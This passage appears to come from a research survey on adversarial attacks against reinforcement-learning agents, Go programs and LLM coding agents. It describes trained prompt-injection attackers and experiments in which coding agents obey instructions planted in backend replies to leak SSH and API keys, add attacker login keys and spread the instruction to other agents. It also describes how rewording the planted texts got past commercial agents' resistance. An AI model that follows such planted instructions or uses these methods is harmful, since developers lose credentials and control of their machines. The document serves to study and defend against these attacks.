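The three policies in the table that lose nothing to the adversary all ignore what they see. The last main theorem of Zhang and colleagues generalises this. The largest loss that the adversary can cause is at most

α · max over *s* and *ŝ* ∈ *B*(*s*) of *D*(π(· | *s*), π(· | *ŝ*)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |*R*|

Here *D* is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the policy assigns the same probabilities to its actions under both observations and 1 if it never takes the same action under both. A policy whose action probabilities barely change across the perturbation set can lose only a little.

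The bound is useful as a guide to training, but its numerical value is very loose. For the first policy in the table, *D* is 1 and α is 19,802, so the bound allows a loss of 19,802, while the actual loss is 100. No policy in this example can lose more than 100, so the bound rules out no possible loss unless *D* is below about 0.005.

Zhang and colleagues turned it into a penalty, or regulariser. For every state that the agent visits in training, the algorithm searches the perturbation set for the observation that changes the action most, and adds the size of that change to the loss:

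κ · Σₛ max over *ŝ* ∈ *B*(*s*) of *D*(π(· | *s*), π(· | *ŝ*))

where κ sets the weight of the penalty. In practice they replaced *D* with quantities that are easier to compute. For simulated robots trained with PPO, this was the squared difference between the average actions, scaled by the policy's own randomness. For Atari games, it was a term that keeps the preferred move on top throughout the set. The perturbation set was always a small box around the true observation, in which each number could shift by at most ε.

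The table gives average scores for two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Humanoid, without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks.

| Training | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, attacked | Humanoid, no attack | Humanoid, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 5,271 | 884 |
| PPO with attacks on half the training steps | 174 | 42 | 234 | 98 |
| PPO with the penalty | 3,523 | 1,403 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

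In Pong, altering each pixel by at most 1/255 lowered a standard policy's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible. A policy trained with the penalty still scored 21 under attack. One way of computing the penalty also yields certificates, which are proofs that no alteration within this limit can change a given action. These certificates covered every action the policy took in Pong, but fewer than half in RoadRunner, a busier game.

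Plain adversarial training, in the middle row, means attacking the agent during training and letting the usual algorithm adapt. Here the resulting agents performed badly even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the training attacks, which were guided by the agent's own value estimates, were also fairly weak. The standard Hopper policy scored 1,799 under such an attack and 734 under the strongest one. In a later comparison by some of the same researchers, training against weak attacks produced a Hopper agent that worked well without an attack (2,755) but was unprepared for the strongest one, under which it scored 291.

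### A learned adversary and a policy with memory

That comparison comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, which separates two sources of weakness. A neural network may misread a slightly altered input, as in the Atari attacks, and a policy can also be fragile when it reads its input perfectly. The paper demonstrates the second weakness with an agent on a grid whose policy is stored in a table rather than a neural network. The adversary can report the agent's position as one of the neighbouring squares, which is enough to send the agent into a trap repeatedly.

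If this adversary stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary POMDP, and past observations help it work out the true position. A standard solver found a policy with only eight memory states that reached almost the best possible score against this adversary.

Finding the best adversary amounts to solving an MDP, so Zhang and colleagues trained a second neural network with PPO to produce the false observations. This adversary needs to run the victim policy but doesn't need access to its internals. Ant, a four-legged robot, normally scores 5,687. The strongest earlier attack reduced its score to 268, and the learned adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

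Their training method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), holds the agent fixed while the adversary improves, then holds the adversary fixed while the agent adapts, and repeats. They also gave the agent an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. For each method they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. Each score is that agent's average under whichever of six types of attack hurt it most.

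| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| PPO with the 2020 penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA without memory | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and a similar penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Memory alone did very little, but it helped once the agent had trained against an adversary, presumably because only then was there a reason to compare new observations with old ones. A coding agent has an excellent memory of its task, but if its training environment had no adversary, it is in the same position as the agent with memory alone.

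These scores reflect only the worst attack tried, so they don't guarantee robustness to stronger ones. The learned adversary hurt agents trained with the penalty more than any earlier attack had. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, also argue that alternating training takes too much computation in large environments and that the penalty is too weak against strong attacks. Their agent instead estimates which true states could lie behind an observation and chooses its action pessimistically, given that uncertainty.

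### Attacks that look normal

An agent with memory may notice that something is wrong, since many of these attacks produce sequences that the real environment never would. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, asked how much harm an attacker can do while avoiding detection. They require that

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε

where ρ is the probability distribution over everything the victim sees and does in a normal run, and ρ_ν is the same distribution under attack. The KL divergence measures how well a statistical test can tell the two apart. At zero, no test does better than guessing.

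Their smallest example has one step and two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim sees the state and picks one of two actions. Without an attack, its expected return is 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim could detect the attack over many runs because it would see the rarer state twice as often as it should. To avoid detection, the attacker can misreport the rarer state every time and the more common state half the time. The victim then sees the two states in their usual proportions, although two-thirds of the reports are false. Its expected return is 1/6, so the need to avoid detection limits the damage only slightly.

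For longer tasks, an undetectable attack can show the victim a false starting state and then how the normal environment would have responded to its actions from there. Other attacks are trained to stay below a chosen level of detectability. On four simulated control tasks, an automatic detector with a 3% false alarm rate caught the earlier SA-MDP attacks almost every time but rarely caught the trained illusory attacks. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also had trouble detecting the illusory attacks, though that is a very small sample.

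Defences that make the policy less sensitive also weakened as the attacker's allowance grew. Averaging over random noise improved the attacked agents' performance by 61% at a small allowance and by 15% at four times that allowance.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that defences had looked better than they were because they were tested against attacks that could change each pixel only slightly. Even when the limit on each pixel is fairly large, such attacks add noise without changing what the image shows, such as pedestrians at a crossing. The paper's attack instead uses an image-generating model to produce false camera views that are realistic and consistent with what the agent has already seen. Some of these views remove the pedestrians, which misinforms the agent much as a false test result would misinform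 a coding agent. The attack broke the known defences and cut the agents' total reward by more than half in various environments.

### What the perturbation set becomes in text

*ComplexMCP* (2026) describes a language model with tools as a POMDP. The SA-MDP's adversary can be added to this POMDP at the point where tool output reaches the agent, but the perturbation set must be defined differently for coding agents.

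In the experiments above, the perturbation set *B*(*s*) was a box of radius ε. For a coding agent, the set depends on who can write to the channel. If the attacker controls part of the true observation, a text *o*, the set contains every text that replaces that part with something the channel can carry and leaves the rest of *o* unchanged. An outsider who can send crash reports can write whatever the report's fields accept. Someone who writes a third-party module may be limited to valid file names, while someone who controls the test server can change the whole test output. McMahan and colleagues' framework allows such sets because the feasible manipulations can depend on both the state and the true observation.

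Unlike these sets, a small box contains only images of the same scene, so the right action is the same for all of them and any change of action is an error. The test server's set includes both a pass and a failure, which call for different actions. Restricting the attacker to small edits does not solve this, because changing "1 failed" to "0 failed" takes one character.

This changes what an agent would learn from the 2020 penalty. The penalty encourages roughly the right behavior against planted instructions, since a log containing one should usually lead to the same action as the log without it. It is harmful against false results, because the agent gives up the benefit of true results in order not to be fooled by forged ones. An agent that acts identically after every text in the test server's set has learned to ignore its tests, like the policy that always stays.

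Text is also discrete. The gradient attack on Atari changes thousands of pixel values by a tiny amount, but a word such as "passed" cannot be changed by a tiny amount. The attack therefore cannot be applied directly to text, and neither can the exact form of the penalty and its certificates, which depend on ranges of numbers. This gives the agent only limited protection, because an attacker can write an ordinary sentence without computing a gradient, and a learned adversary can choose words as easily as numbers.

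In some ways the theory's adversary is stronger than a real attacker. It knows the true state and can falsify every observation, whereas someone who sends a fake crash report writes it once, in advance, without seeing the agent's work. The worst-case value is therefore pessimistic for most attacks. But Kos and Song's experiment suggests that one well-timed text can be enough for an attack to succeed, and any text a coding agent reads stays in its prompt for many rounds.

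The theory also assumes that the attacker does not change the true state. A forged test result meets this condition, but a planted file name does not, because the file really has that name. McMahan and colleagues class such changes as state attacks, and their result about computing the best attack also covers them.

### Memory and a second check

Statistical monitoring may not expose forged test results. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 70% of an agent's patches are correct, and that an attacker controls the test server and knows which ones. The attacker reports a pass for every wrong patch and a failure for three-sevenths of the correct ones. The pass rate is still 70%, but 43% of the patches that pass are wrong, and every patch that fails is correct. This is Franzmeyer and colleagues' one-step attack with different numbers. An agent that looks only at test results cannot detect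 it, however many past results it remembers.

Unlike the victims in these experiments, a coding agent can check another source. If the three-state example had a third action that earned nothing, left the state unchanged and made the next observation truthful, an agent with memory would need to use it only once. It could then keep track of the true state by working out where each move leads, and ignore the adversary. It would lose one step of reward and earn 99 from every starting state, compared with 50 for a policy that picks actions by coin flip. An agent without memory would have to check again before every useful action, and would earn 49.7.

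In theory, a second check combined with memory recovers nearly everything, but in practice the agent also has to know which channel the attacker cannot reach. Software also changes in ways the agent cannot predict, such as when a colleague updates a package, so the result of one check does not stay valid indefinitely.

### Which results survive

| Result for SA-MDPs | For a coding agent |
|---|---|
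| The best attack on a fixed policy solves an MDP | Holds if the adversary's state includes the agent's history. The problem is too large to solve exactly, but attackers can learn by trial. |
| A random policy can beat every deterministic one | Holds. If an agent checks only reported failures, an attacker can forge passes; random checks of both are harder to exploit. |
| There may be no policy that is best from every starting state | Holds, even with memory. A reliable second check can make the conflict small. |
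| A best policy exists for known starting probabilities | Holds for tasks of limited length and finitely many possible texts, but nobody can compute it at this scale. |
| The loss is limited by how much the actions change | A version holds, but it is uninformative wherever the agent ought to react to text that an attacker can write. |
| Certificates that no permitted alteration changes an action | Do not carry over to free text. |

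Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) come closest to a certificate for language models in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They treat a conversation as an SA-MDP in which the adversary writes the user's messages, and calculate a lower bound on the probability that the model stays safe for *k* turns. The guarantee covers only changes of a few characters to a reference message. They state that it does not extend to attacks that work through meaning, which include every planted instruction and false result discussed so far.

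Long tasks weaken even this guarantee. If the model is guaranteed at least a 0.95 probability of staying safe in each turn, multiplying these probabilities guarantees only 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20, and about 0.014 after 83, the average length of an OpenHands attempt at the end of Du and colleagues' training. Guaranteeing 0.9 over 83 turns would require at least 0.9987 in each. Liu and colleagues obtain better guarantees by assuming that a conversation moves between a few regions of relative safety. In one of their worked cases, this raises the guarantee after 20 turns from 0.12 to 0.24. The models they tested stayed safe more often than guaranteed, and an attacker rarely controls every observation a coding agent receives, so the real risk may be much smaller than these figures suggest. Only experiments on the agents themselves can establish how much smaller.

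## Attackers that learn to beat a fixed agent

In an SA-MDP, the adversary replaces the agent's observation directly. Most real attackers can influence what the victim sees only by acting in a world they share with it. A pedestrian can walk into a self-driving car's view but cannot change the pixels in its camera, and a trader can place orders that appear in a rival's market data but cannot alter other people's orders. The stranger who sends a fake crash report to Sentry is in the same position, because submitting a report is an ordinary use of the service.

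An adversarial policy is an attacker trained to make a fixed victim policy fail by acting in an environment they share. Researchers first trained such attackers against simulated robots and Go programs, and more recently against language-model agents.

### Simulated robot games

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) uses four two-player games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. Sumo Humans is a wrestling match between two-legged robots, and Sumo Ants is one between four-legged robots. Each robot senses its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims came from earlier research, which trained them for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against older versions of their opponents. This method, self-play, is supposed to make a policy robust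 to whatever an opponent tries.

The attacker could observe the victim's actions but not its weights. As in an SA-MDP, attacking a fixed policy means solving an ordinary MDP, except that the attacker's action is now a legal move and not a false observation. If *a* is the attacker's action, *v* the victim's and π the victim's policy, the transition probabilities are

*p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σᵥ π(*v* | *s*) *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *v*)

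where *T* describes the physics of the game.

Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker with PPO for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

In You Shall Not Pass, the best attacker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The attacker never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Sumo Humans, where falling means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less than normal opponents did.

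Gleave and colleagues also tested whether any strange behaviour would confuse the victims, using an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of matches in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so strangeness alone was not enough in those two games. In Kick and Defend they won between 30% and 50%, which suggests that those victims were fairly weak to begin with.

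### Blinding the victim

In the most informative experiment, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the opponent's joint positions with constant values from a typical starting position. They changed nothing else.

| Opponent in You Shall Not Pass | Opponent's wins, runner can see | Opponent's wins, runner blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | At most 1% |

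Seeing the opponent helps the runner against a normal blocker but badly hurts it against the attacker. The attack therefore works through an observation channel that the runner had learned to use, as we would expect for test output if the first claim about coding agents is right. The experiment provides less evidence about the second claim, because all the victims were trained by reinforcement learning and there is no differently trained runner for comparison.

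Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of the victims' networks during games against a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to them, and calculated how probable the victims' activations were in games against other opponents. The attacker induced the least probable activations, but the random opponent induced activations that were only slightly more probable. The random opponent rarely won, so unfamiliar activations cannot fully explain the attacker's wins; the attacker had found unfamiliar situations in which the victim also responded badly.

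The attacks were much less effective in Sumo Ants, where the opponent's position consists of 15 numbers, than in Sumo Humans, where it consists of 24. Gleave and colleagues conclude that a policy becomes easier to attack as the attacker controls more of its input. If so, agents that read long logs would be more vulnerable, but the evidence is weak. The robots in Sumo Ants have four legs and are harder to topple, which could also explain the difference.

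Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the attacker lost its skill against normal blockers. One retrained against both kept more of that skill, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first attacker had. They won instead by lying where the runner would trip over them. The retraining had apparently stopped attackers from confusing the runner, but not from physically obstructing it.

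### Superhuman Go programs

The robots were not very skilled, so better players might have resisted the attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Before each move, KataGo uses a neural network to search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

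During a game, the attackers could only place stones or pass, like any player. They could also run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but could not read its weights. They learned from games against a frozen KataGo and used its network to predict its replies. An untrained attacker would have lost every game to the full program, so Wang and colleagues started with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attackers improved.

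The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented such passes, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's budget. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often notices the danger only one move before the capture. The attack also works without the patch:

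| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

Although the last two rates come from only 50 games each, the trend clearly shows that more search helps but does not solve the problem. Ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on expensive home hardware.

Human amateurs beat both attackers, so neither attacker had become good at Go. A Go expert on the research team studied the second attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. The expert won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous advantage. The second attacker transferred poorly to other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though even these rates are remarkable for a player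 that amateurs can beat.

Strong average play therefore does not imply worst-case robustness. In the card game *Legends of Code and Magic*, agents closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, according to *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), although that figure rests on one training run per agent. In every training game, KataGo at least faced an opponent that was trying to win. An ordinary coding sandbox has no opponent, so high scores on coding benchmarks are even weaker evidence of robustness.

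### Defending a Go program

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The old attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network when KataGo used a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games in each round played against the latest attacker. In the other, they built a new program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, in case convolutional networks could not recognise large rings because they process the board through small local patches.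 The new program played at a professional level.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Another ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack, which uses no ring | 91% at 512 visits |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 42% at 65,536 visits |
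| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from outside the series | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All these search budgets except the vision transformer's are well above what KataGo needs to be superhuman. The gift attack took only 6% of the victim's training compute, and the attacker from outside the nine-round series took less than 5%.

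The defences did help. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker in the series, and the attacker from outside almost stopped winning once KataGo searched more deeply. The December 2023 version also improved with search. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the first attack in the table won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But KataGo had to learn to stop each variation of the ring attack separately, even though to a human the variations differ only slightly and are all about equally easy to stop.

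Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. They therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help. Wang and colleagues likewise noted that retraining their attacker against the defended KataGo took more computing for each point of win rate than the original attack had. A successful defence may still be possible, but both results show that testing a defence only against the attacks it was trained on is nearly useless. An adaptive attack, optimised against the particular defence, is a much better test.

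### Models that write planted instructions

Against a language-model agent, the attacker acts by supplying text. Three methods train a small language model to write planted instructions that make a fixed agent carry out the attacker's goal. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) introduces AutoInject. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attacker for testing defences, and *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends it to newer models by training it on a sequence of victims.

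| | AutoInject | PISmith | Sequence of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
| What it sees before writing | The attacker's goal and the user's task | The goal, the user's instruction and the material the victim will read | The same as PISmith |
| What it learns afterwards | Whether the victim carried out the goal and, optionally, whether it finished the user's task | Whether the victim carried out the goal | Whether the victim carried out the goal |
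| Reward | A weighted sum of these results and a comparison score | 1 for success, 0 for failure | 1 for success, 0 for failure |

None of the attackers can see the victim's weights or token probabilities. All three methods use GRPO or a variant of it, which learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, and early in training nearly every attack fails. If one attempt succeeds with probability *s*, a group of *K* attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

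1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

With eight attempts per group, 34% of groups are useful when *s* is 5%, 0.8% when *s* is 0.1%, and none when the victim never fails.

### AutoInject and PISmith

AutoInject uses a second language model to compare each new text with the best one so far and estimate the probability that the new one is more likely to work, so the attacker can earn a better reward even before any attack has succeeded. Chen and colleagues tested AutoInject on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat while some of the data they read contains planted instructions.

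| Victim | Best fixed template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

Some of AutoInject's advantage comes from repeated attempts, because it trains separately on each combination of user task and attack goal, with up to 260 trials against the victim. On the banking tasks with GPT-5 nano, the full method succeeded in 36.6% of cases. Repeated sampling alone, with no comparison model and no updates to the attacker's weights, reached 17.4%, so reinforcement learning and the denser reward together roughly doubled the success rate.

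On a selection of the hardest tasks, AutoInject also succeeded in 21.9% of cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist planted instructions. The best template succeeded in 3.1%.

When the reward included the user's task, GPT-5 nano completed 90% of user tasks under attack, compared with 80% without an attack. Selection probably explains the increase, because training continued until both the attack and the user's task succeeded or the trials ran out. The result still shows that an attack can succeed without causing a visible failure, so a developer who checks only whether the bug is fixed may not notice it.

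PISmith handles rare successes differently. Yin, Geng and colleagues found that an attacker trained with ordinary GRPO soon produced near-copies of the few texts that worked, so it stopped exploring before it found anything better. PISmith adds a reward for variety when the texts become too similar, and it gives successful attempts up to several times their normal weight while successes are rare. After training on only 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, it attacked Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 datasets. A single text succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for an attacker trained with ordinary GRPO. The rate was 9% without the reward for variety and 57% without the extra weight.

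Those 13 datasets mostly involve answering questions about a document. Agents are harder to attack because the victim has to choose the tool the attacker wants and fill in the right details, such as an account number. On AgentDojo, one PISmith text succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o mini and 24% against GPT-5 nano. Training the attacker on more varied examples raised the GPT-5 nano rate to 52%, so the lower rate reflected the attacker's training as much as the victim's robustness.

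### When every attempt fails

By September 2026, rewards had become so sparse against some newer victim models that training an attacker directly against them could fail completely. Yin, Jin and colleagues trained PISmith against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, and neither run produced a successful attack in the evaluation. Judged by that result alone, both models would have looked safe.

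The remedy resembles the training of the Go attackers. The attacker first trains against a victim it can sometimes beat, then moves to a harder one. Before each move, the researchers check that the attacker already has some success against the next victim. They evaluate the results on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 attack cases in shopping, daily life and GitHub work.

| Victims in training, in order | Tested on | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
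|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The attacker's success depended almost entirely on which intermediate victims it trained against. GPT-4o mini was too easy a target to prepare it for Luna, and training on GPT-5 nano alone did not prepare it for Terra. Any low success rate in this literature may therefore reflect a poorly trained attacker rather than a robust agent.

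The overall rates include GitHub cases, the domain on which the attacker trained. Against Terra, a single attempt succeeded in 29.2% of GitHub cases, 17.9% of daily-life cases and 7.9% of shopping cases, so the attack generalised to other domains but succeeded clearly less often there. If the ten attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed in every case, at least one would have succeeded in 87% of cases. The actual figure was 45%, so Terra resisted all ten attempts in more than half of the cases and was repeatedly vulnerable in some of the others.

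The attacker trained on Terra also worked on six models it had not been trained against. A single attempt succeeded 21.4% of the time against GPT-6-Luna, and success rates across the six ranged from 6.6% for Gemini-3.6-flash to 71.4% for DeepSeek-v4-flash. Attempts succeeded 49.0% of the time against a Qwen model with a recent defence against adaptive attacks. A standard fixed template had succeeded 3.6% of the time against that model and never against the other five. An attacker without access to a company's agent can therefore practise on a different model and still have a reasonable chance of success. Developers can also use trained attackers as opponents for their own models.

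These experiments show that attackers can exploit the agents, including those trained to resist attack. They do not show that agents trust execution feedback more than other text, because the planted instructions appeared in emails, web pages and similar data. Also, no experiment compared a victim agent before and after reinforcement learning on code.

### Poisoned files and live opponents

AutoInject and PISmith share a training method with attackers in games, but the analogy is looser than this suggests. A Go attacker replies to each of KataGo's moves, while AutoInject and PISmith write one text before the agent starts work. They adapt between attempts, but within any one task the agent faces a fixed perturbation.

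| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do during the task | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| A file in the project | Nothing more | One fixed choice from the perturbation set |
| Crash reports or issues | Add more text, usually without seeing the agent's work | Several choices made in advance |
| A live service | Answer each request in light of earlier ones | An opponent in a game |
| The connection between agent and tools | Alter any reply | The adversary of an SA-MDP |

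A live service is the closest match to the opponents that Gleave and colleagues trained. It can repeat an instruction that the agent ignored and, as Fu and colleagues point out, base its later replies on what the agent has done. A file cannot do either, but an attacker who can run a copy of the agent in private can learn in advance how it tends to react and write the file accordingly.

*Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest language-model experiment to an attack during the task. The victim is a team of agents that all run the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a form of GRPO, intercepts one agent's tool calls and their results. At each turn it can alter a result or leave it unchanged, with at most three alterations in the whole task. It receives its main reward when the team fails. In one team arrangement, the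 attack reduced the share of small programming problems solved from 67.5% to 38.6%, while the best of the simpler attacks reduced it to 46.3%. Good timing may explain the advantage, but this attacker also had a memory of past successes and more training, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

When an agent is supposed to cooperate with another system, making the pair fail is a weak test of whether the agent trusts that system too much. Go is zero-sum, so an opponent that beats KataGo with legal moves has exposed a real weakness. A coding agent is supposed to cooperate with its test server, and if the server returns nonsense, even a perfect agent may be unable to finish the task. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses this problem in games that are not zero-sum, where ordinary adversarial training tends to produce partners that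 sabotage the game. Its method instead searches for partners that exploit a mistaken assumption. In one game, a policy that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with such a partner, because it relied on the two players always moving around each other clockwise.

The attack success rate for planted instructions largely avoids the difficulty, because a merely broken tool would not lead an agent to send money to a particular account. A fair test of false results has to leave the agent some way to discover the truth.

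## The same planted instruction in different channels

To test whether agents trust some channels more than others, researchers must keep the planted instruction fixed and change only the channel in which it appears. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026 and found large differences between channels. Attack success rates across these experiments ranged from zero to nearly 100%, and trust is only one possible explanation for the differences.

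### A compromised backend

To test the threat from a colleague's compromised service, Fu and colleagues wrote a to-do list application. One developer owns its backend, the part that runs on a server, and a second developer's coding agent has to repair a failing test that calls this backend. The attacker controls only the backend's replies. A particular request returns a failure message containing a planted instruction, and all other requests get normal replies. The attacker cannot force the agent to make that request, but the task leads the agent to it.

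The attacker has one of ten goals. Five are to expose information, such as the machine's network address or an SSH key, which is a file that gives access to other computers. Four are to change the developer's environment, for example by installing a package the attacker chose or adding the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for login. The tenth is to make the agent repeat a pointless repair up to 100 times. Fu and colleagues used fake credentials and counted a success only when the agent completed the action, so a stolen key had to reach the attacker's address. The agent ran its commands without human approval.

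The experiment used versions of the application in Python, Go, Java and Rust and ran five models in mini-swe-agent, a small open-source agent program for research. It included 15 trials of each combination of conditions, 3,000 in total, and the attack succeeded in 2,845 of them (94.8%). Success rates varied little by language, from 94.3% to 95.9%, as expected, since the four programs do the same thing. Even the hardest goal, adding the attacker's login key, was achieved in 80.3% of trials. When the agent was tricked into the pointless repair, it used 12 million tokens on average, compared with 6,000 for the normal task.

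The two models specialised in code, Qwen3-coder and Codestral-2508, had an average attack success rate of 96.5%, compared with 93.7% for the three general models. The gap comes entirely from GPT-5.4-mini, at 86.3%. The other two general models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 97.4%. The gap is therefore at most weak evidence that specialising in code makes a model more vulnerable to these attacks. The models also come from different companies, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any kind of training.

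Fu and colleagues also tested what the backend can do by staying active. In one test it sent three planted instructions, each only after the agent had carried out the previous one, and all three models tested completed the sequence in all 15 trials. In another, the first agent copied the planted instruction into a new test file, where a fresh agent found it, obeyed it and copied it again. This chain reached the experiment's limit of five steps with every model. When ten agents working for different developers used the same malicious backend, it compromised between 8.5 and 9.9 of them on average, depending on the model.

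### A file, a log and a reply

For three of the ten goals, Fu and colleagues put the same text, byte for byte, in three places: a debugging document in the project, a log about the current failure, and the backend's reply to the agent's own request. The user asked the agent to look at the document or the log, so the model read the text in every trial.

| Where the agent read the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
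|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log of the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each figure covers 45 trials, 15 for each goal. With GPT-5.4-mini, the text worked in 4 trials as a document and in 42 as a reply, a difference far too large to be chance. For the goal of stealing an API key (a password that programs use), the document never worked with either model, while the reply worked in 14 of 15 trials with each.

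This is the most direct evidence for the first claim, because the reply, unlike the document, is execution feedback. But it rests on three texts in one small application, and Fu and colleagues wrote them to accompany a live test failure. A text written to suit a document might have worked better there.

### Codex and Claude Code

The same attacks were less successful against commercial agents. On the Python application, the success rate against GPT-5.4-mini fell from 84.7% in mini-swe-agent to 61.3% in Codex, and the rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code. Each pair used the same model, so the difference must come from the program around it, through its standing instructions, tools or checks.

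Both products still revealed the network address and deleted the record of the agent's work in every trial, but neither ever loosened a folder's permissions or added the attacker's login key. Fu and colleagues then reworded the texts for those last two goals and a third that the products had mostly resisted. Success rates rose from 0–13.3% to 33.3–73.3% in Codex, and from 0% to 40.0% for each of the three goals in Claude Code. So at least part of the products' resistance depended on the wording rather than the requested action. Fu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of document, log and reply in either product, so the channel effect there could be smaller or larger.

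### Warnings and rules

Fu and colleagues also tried two additions to the agent's standing instructions. The first was a general warning that test failures and tool replies may contain unsafe instructions. The second was a list of forbidden actions, such as reading credentials, sending local information elsewhere and changing permissions. They paired each attack with a similar but legitimate request delivered through the same failing test. For example, they paired deleting the agent's work history with deleting stale cache files.

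| Addition | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
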